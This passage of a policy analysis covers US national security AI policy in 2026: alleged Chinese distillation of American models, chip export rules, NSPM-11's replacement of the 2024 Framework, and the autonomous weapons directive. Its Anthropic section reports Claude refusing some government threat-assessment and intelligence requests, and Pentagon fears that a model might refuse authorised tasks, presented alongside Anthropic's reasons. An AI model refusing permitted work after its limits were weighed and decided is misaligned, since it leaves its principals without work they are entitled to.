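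The advisory gives names, dates and lists of models, but not the evidence behind them. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek can't have used either to train the original version of R1, which had been available since early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

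Reuters' findings independently support the general accusation. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from research into mainstream industrial use, with Beijing's encouragement. The findings don't show how much distillation contributed to any leading Chinese model.

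Whether distillation counts as theft is also disputed. Some legal specialists told the Journal that a model's answers are unlikely to be intellectual property in the way a book is, and that the student model learns from them without copying them. The American complaint about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service is stronger. A company could sue over those, but would have trouble proving who was behind an overseas intermediary.

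China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private when the US Commerce Department raised the issue in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, The Straits Times reports.

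The strength of the national security argument also depends on which skill a company copies. The advisory's examples include software engineering, which is close to hacking, but also creative writing and customer service dialogue. Copying the last two may cost American companies sales, but it doesn't give anyone a dangerous ability.

### Sanctions and chips

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names, would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. As of late November, no organisation appears to have been added to the list for distillation. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the executive branch to identify the companies responsible within 180 days, publish their names and consider them for the Entity List. According to Just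 Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. The article favours sanctions on the grounds that Chinese laboratories gain a lot from these campaigns and face almost no consequences.

Penalties would also hurt some American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers for links to the listed laboratories, and startups with products built on Chinese open-weight models might face legal questions. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies warned in a July open letter against "sweeping restrictions" on useful techniques.

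The administration acted first on chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they can't import. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that chip sellers need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China and other restricted countries access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The department says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

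The rule's main test doesn't mention distillation, but distillation weakens chip controls by letting a developer get more from limited computing power, and tighter controls give developers more reason to distil. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo written after NSTM-4, urged the White House to address this link. The rule could have a large effect. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

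### Objections to government access

Companies that accept help from the NSA have to show it how they protect their models, and perhaps where that protection is weak. The same agency spies on foreign computer networks and, under the June 2026 order, sets the secret threshold for covered models. NSPM-11 doesn't bar the NSA from using what it learns in a security partnership for either purpose. A developer might reasonably worry that a joint exercise meant to find weaknesses in its security would also show officials what its next model can do.

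Critics had already questioned how voluntary the June order's scheme was. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that a company can decline to take part but "can't decline the label" of a covered model. The partnerships in NSPM-11 involve no label, and a company can refuse to join them. But the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, one of which is to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". It doesn't list refusal as a reason to end a contract, but a company with large defence contracts may prefer not to take the risk.

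Agencies can grant exceptions to the contract rule for up to a year, for reasons that include sharing intelligence about threats, so they can still help protect a company that is in dispute with the government. This is sensible, because foreign spies would want a leading developer's model weights whatever the administration thought of the company.

Detecting distillation also affects users' privacy, because a provider has to examine accounts and sometimes conversations, and the evidence it passes to an intelligence agency could include innocent customers' data. NSPM-11 prohibits unlawful surveillance in general terms, but section 4(c) sets no limits on what customer data companies may hand over or how long agencies may keep it. A partnership could avoid much of this problem by sharing only technical signs of a distillation campaign, such as payment patterns and network addresses.

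Government vetting could also drive away some of the people companies most need. Many leading AI researchers come from abroad, and some might leave or never apply if a security agency looked into their families and contacts. Without vetting, though, a company has little chance of spotting an employee whom a foreign government is paying or threatening.

Uncertainty about antitrust law is another obstacle. Developers already exchange some information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security reports that they hold back because they aren't sure what the law allows competitors to tell each other. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured companies that antitrust law shouldn't stop them from sharing cybersecurity information. A similar statement on distillation would let developers warn one another directly, with less need for an intelligence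 agency to pass warnings between them.

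## The government's own use of AI: defence and intelligence agencies

The agencies that guard American models from foreign spies also use AI, for example to analyse intelligence, write software and help choose targets. In 2024 Biden made the head of each agency responsible for the risks of its AI and banned some uses. Trump rescinded that arrangement in June 2026. He put more weight on fast adoption and on commanders' responsibility for the results, and told officials to write the detailed rules within months. The Defense Department missed its deadline for the rules on autonomous weapons.

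### The 2024 Framework

In NSM-25, Biden told agency heads to monitor, assess and reduce the risks of the AI their agencies developed or used. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set detailed rules for AI in national security systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework regulated three kinds of use: prohibited uses, "high-impact" uses, and uses that affect federal personnel, such as hiring.

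Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike, unless the agency had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates;
- remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

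The nuclear ban covered the steps that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. AI could therefore help analyse a missile warning, but a person still had to take part before the warning shaped the president's decision. Some of the other bans added little to existing law, such as the ban on using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech.

A use was high-impact if the AI system's output was a main basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, safety or people's rights. Such uses included identifying people in real time from their faces or other biometric data for military action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist. From 22 April 2025, an agency had to assess the risks of such a use, test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the project evaluate it. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh"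 the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

Each agency's chief AI officer applied the rules and chaired a governance board of senior officials, including those responsible for privacy and for the agency's main mission. The officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, but had to tell the national security adviser within three days. Waivers could not permit prohibited uses. The Defense Department and ODNI also had to publish a yearly count of their waivers. Biden set up a coordination group of chief AI officers, co-chaired by those of ODNI and the Defense Department, to keep the agencies' policies consistent.

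The arrangement relied heavily on agencies policing themselves. The White House told chief AI officers both to remove barriers to using AI and to enforce the limits on it. Enforcing those limits would have been harder for an officer whose superiors wanted a system quickly. The Framework left autonomous weapons to a separate Defense Department directive.

### The Action Plan

The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that the Defense Department adopt AI faster, starting with a list of tasks it could automate. It also recommended that the department set up a virtual proving ground to test AI and autonomous systems in simulation. The department would first work out the technical, security and funding requirements.

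Two other recommendations concerned reliability. The Defense Department, with help from NIST and ODNI, was to keep improving its responsible-AI toolkits, which project teams use to find and reduce risks. ODNI was to publish an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies in consultation with the Defense Department and CAISI. Such a standard would give the agencies a common way to show that a system is secure and works as intended, so that one agency could rely on another's checks.

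None of this repealed the Framework, so for almost a year agencies had both Biden's binding safeguards and Trump's recommendations to move faster. The two were compatible, since an agency can automate more of its work and still test each system first.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

In June 2026 Trump organised his policy for military and intelligence AI under four headings. "Adoption" means giving staff access to the most advanced models without delay. "Adaptation" means using commercial and open-source technology from various suppliers, and building systems inside government where commercial ones are unsuitable. "Assurance" covers testing, security and control. "Accountability" makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use.

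Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed. That is a fair description of the emphasis, although the assurance pillar requires AI testing across all the national security agencies. The Framework made its detailed safeguards compulsory only for high-impact uses and those affecting federal personnel. Trump's testing requirement is therefore broader, but it doesn't specify the steps an agency must complete or when to reject a system.

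### Vendors and contracts

The assurance pillar also covers companies' control over their products. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or stop its use. A company also can't materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

A commercial model usually runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, so the provider can switch it off or replace it with a new version. To comply, an agency might need to run its own copy on government computers and control the updates. That would protect a military unit from losing a tool during an operation, but it would also make it harder for a developer to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. The White House described the rule less strictly in its fact sheet,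 as a ban on disabling or changing a system without prior approval, which would leave room for an agreed shutdown.

Trump backed the policy by requiring agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in the four pillars, even if the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can do this "for default", which treats the company as having failed to perform, or "for convenience", which doesn't require the company to be at fault. An agency head who grants an exception must report it to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days.

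The policies are broad, and the agency itself judges whether a company has shown a pattern of acting against them. For instance, the memorandum doesn't specify whether a developer that repeatedly insisted on limits to military use would be obstructing the "adoption" pillar or only negotiating.

### The deadlines of September and October 2026

The main tasks that affect how agencies use AI had these deadlines:

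| Due in 2026 | Task | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Defense Department |
| 3 September | Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB |
| 3 September | Plan computing facilities and an AI test range | The president's science adviser and OMB |
| 3 October | Make it quicker to buy models from several companies | Defense Department, ODNI and other agencies with intelligence units |
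| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Defense Department, through the NSA, and ODNI |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy on AI risk, with basic security practices | ODNI, Defense Department and NSA |
| 3 October | Start training staff with a common curriculum | ODNI and Defense Department |

The weapons directive was late, but it is unclear how many of the other tasks the agencies finished on time. The testing methods and the joint strategy go to White House officials for review before publication, so the agencies could have met those deadlines without the public seeing the result.

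The governance policy matters most for the safeguards, because it should replace the Framework. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without naming the Framework, but the Framework almost certainly counts as associated guidance because it was written to fulfil section 4.2 of NSM-25. If so, it lapsed on 5 June, while the new policy wasn't due for another 90 days. Agencies could follow their own internal rules in the meantime, since the White House told them to update those rules only after the new guidance came out.

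The replacement policy could be similar to Biden's. Trump wanted it to match OMB's rules for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate, including a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. That memorandum kept chief AI officers, the high-impact category, and testing and risk assessment before use. If officials copied those parts into the new policy, they would restore much of Biden's procedure.

The Defense Department has also issued an instruction, which took effect on 8 September, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Under the instruction, a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. It doesn't appear to be one of the tasks in NSPM-11, but it shows that the department can write specific safeguards while rushing to adopt AI.

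### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every shot. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, told reporters when the revised version came out that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

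Trump wanted the directive updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. Officials were still revising it in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a *Washington Post* report. The department does not appear to have issued the new version since.

Part of the difficulty may be that specialists disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the term should cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile itself. By contrast, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) favours updating the existing definitions.

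The wider definition would bring more systems under the directive, including some in which a person formally approves each target. If such a system proposed 1,000 targets to one officer in a 12-hour shift, the officer would have about 43 seconds for each, which may be too little to do more than accept the software's proposal. A rule based only on whether a human was involved would treat this system the same as one that proposed ten targets.

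Other documents suggest that the department expects people to play a smaller part. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of the military's targeting doctrine, made while the Framework was still in force. The revised doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and suggests that future wars "may require" completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two accounts can both be true, because the official described current practice and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future.

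The United States took a similar position abroad. In September, American and Russian delegates at UN talks in Geneva spent about 15 hours weakening draft rules on autonomous weapons, Adevărul reports. They got provisions removed, including one that would have required a person to check targets identified by AI before an attack. This may indicate what the new directive will contain, but governments often refuse to be bound by treaties on practices they follow anyway.

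The department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together. Officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Unless the department finishes the directive soon, it will design the command under rules that the president has called on it to update.

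Congress could also set limits by law. By July 2026 a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic began before NSPM-11, and it shows what the vendor rule is for. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

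Negotiations failed, and in February 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That month, Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Officials cited other problems besides the two limits. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but kept the two limits. A later disagreement over a military operation abroad added to officials' doubts about whether Claude would work when they needed it.

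The department argues that voters and Congress can hold the government to account for how it fights but have no such control over a software company. In its view, a supplier that can forbid a lawful use has a kind of veto over military operations. It also argues that a commander can't plan an operation around a tool that may refuse a task halfway through.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. A company that knows its product's weaknesses has good reason to warn customers against some uses, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The department could also buy from other companies, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House.

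Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the designation made under one of them was unlawful. That law is aimed largely at adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems. Lin found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company because it had criticised the government, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, carried by Formosa Deportiva under ABC News' headline.

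On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law is broader because it covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a system, whatever their motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought officials could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. It also rejected the claim that the department had punished the company for its opinions.

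Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits does not pose the kind of danger that justifies a blacklist under this law, according to Formosa Deportiva. Her view has a good deal of force, since a customer can plan around a limit in its contract but not around hidden sabotage. But the majority was also concerned about restrictions trained into the model, and nobody can list in advance every request a model will refuse.

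The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. The department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't extend to the rest of the government. The panel delayed the ruling's effect, according to Press Rundown, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal. No later decision appears to have changed this.

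NSPM-11 would settle only part of a similar dispute in future. An agency with its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry about the company switching it off, but the copy keeps any refusals trained into the model. The memorandum also doesn't explicitly forbid companies from putting limits on use in contracts, though it gives agencies reasons to reject those limits and to drop companies that keep insisting on them.

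If companies can't limit how the government uses AI, the government's own rules have to. Those rules were unusually unsettled in the autumn of 2026.

### Guardrails and the chain of command

Four days after Trump signed the memorandum, the privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that he paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The table compares the public texts.

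| | 2024 Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | A human must stay in the loop | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Specific bans, such as tracking people solely for using their rights | No "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
| Checks before use | Listed steps for high-impact uses | Testing for all systems; no listed steps |
| Responsible officials | Agency heads, chief AI officers and governance boards | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
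| Public reporting | Yearly count of waivers; public oversight reports where possible | None |

The administration replies that accountability belongs to the chain of command. In its fact sheet, the White House said this chain runs from the American people through the president they elect to the soldier, and called civil liberties "non-negotiable". Commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use at every level. This has an advantage over a system of boards and waivers, in which several officials may each approve part of a decision without any of them feeling responsible for the whole.

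However, a commander can be responsible for the use of an AI system without knowing what to check. An officer who receives a list of targets from the system can't judge the system's error rate from the list alone. Someone has to have tested the system under similar conditions and explained its weaknesses to its users. The Framework spelled out both steps for high-impact uses. Under NSPM-11, a commander could be held responsible for a mistake that better testing would have prevented.

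The charge that Trump removed guardrails is therefore accurate about the public text, but the practical loss is harder to judge. The constitutional and legal limits on surveillance remain, and the nuclear rule may continue in the classified annex or in the Pentagon's own policy. Agencies had to start following the Framework's main safeguards three months after Trump took office, and the public has little evidence of how thoroughly they did. Losing the Framework would matter much less if the new governance policy requires similar checks before AI is used, but outsiders may struggle to find out whether it does because the memorandum doesn't require the policy to be public.
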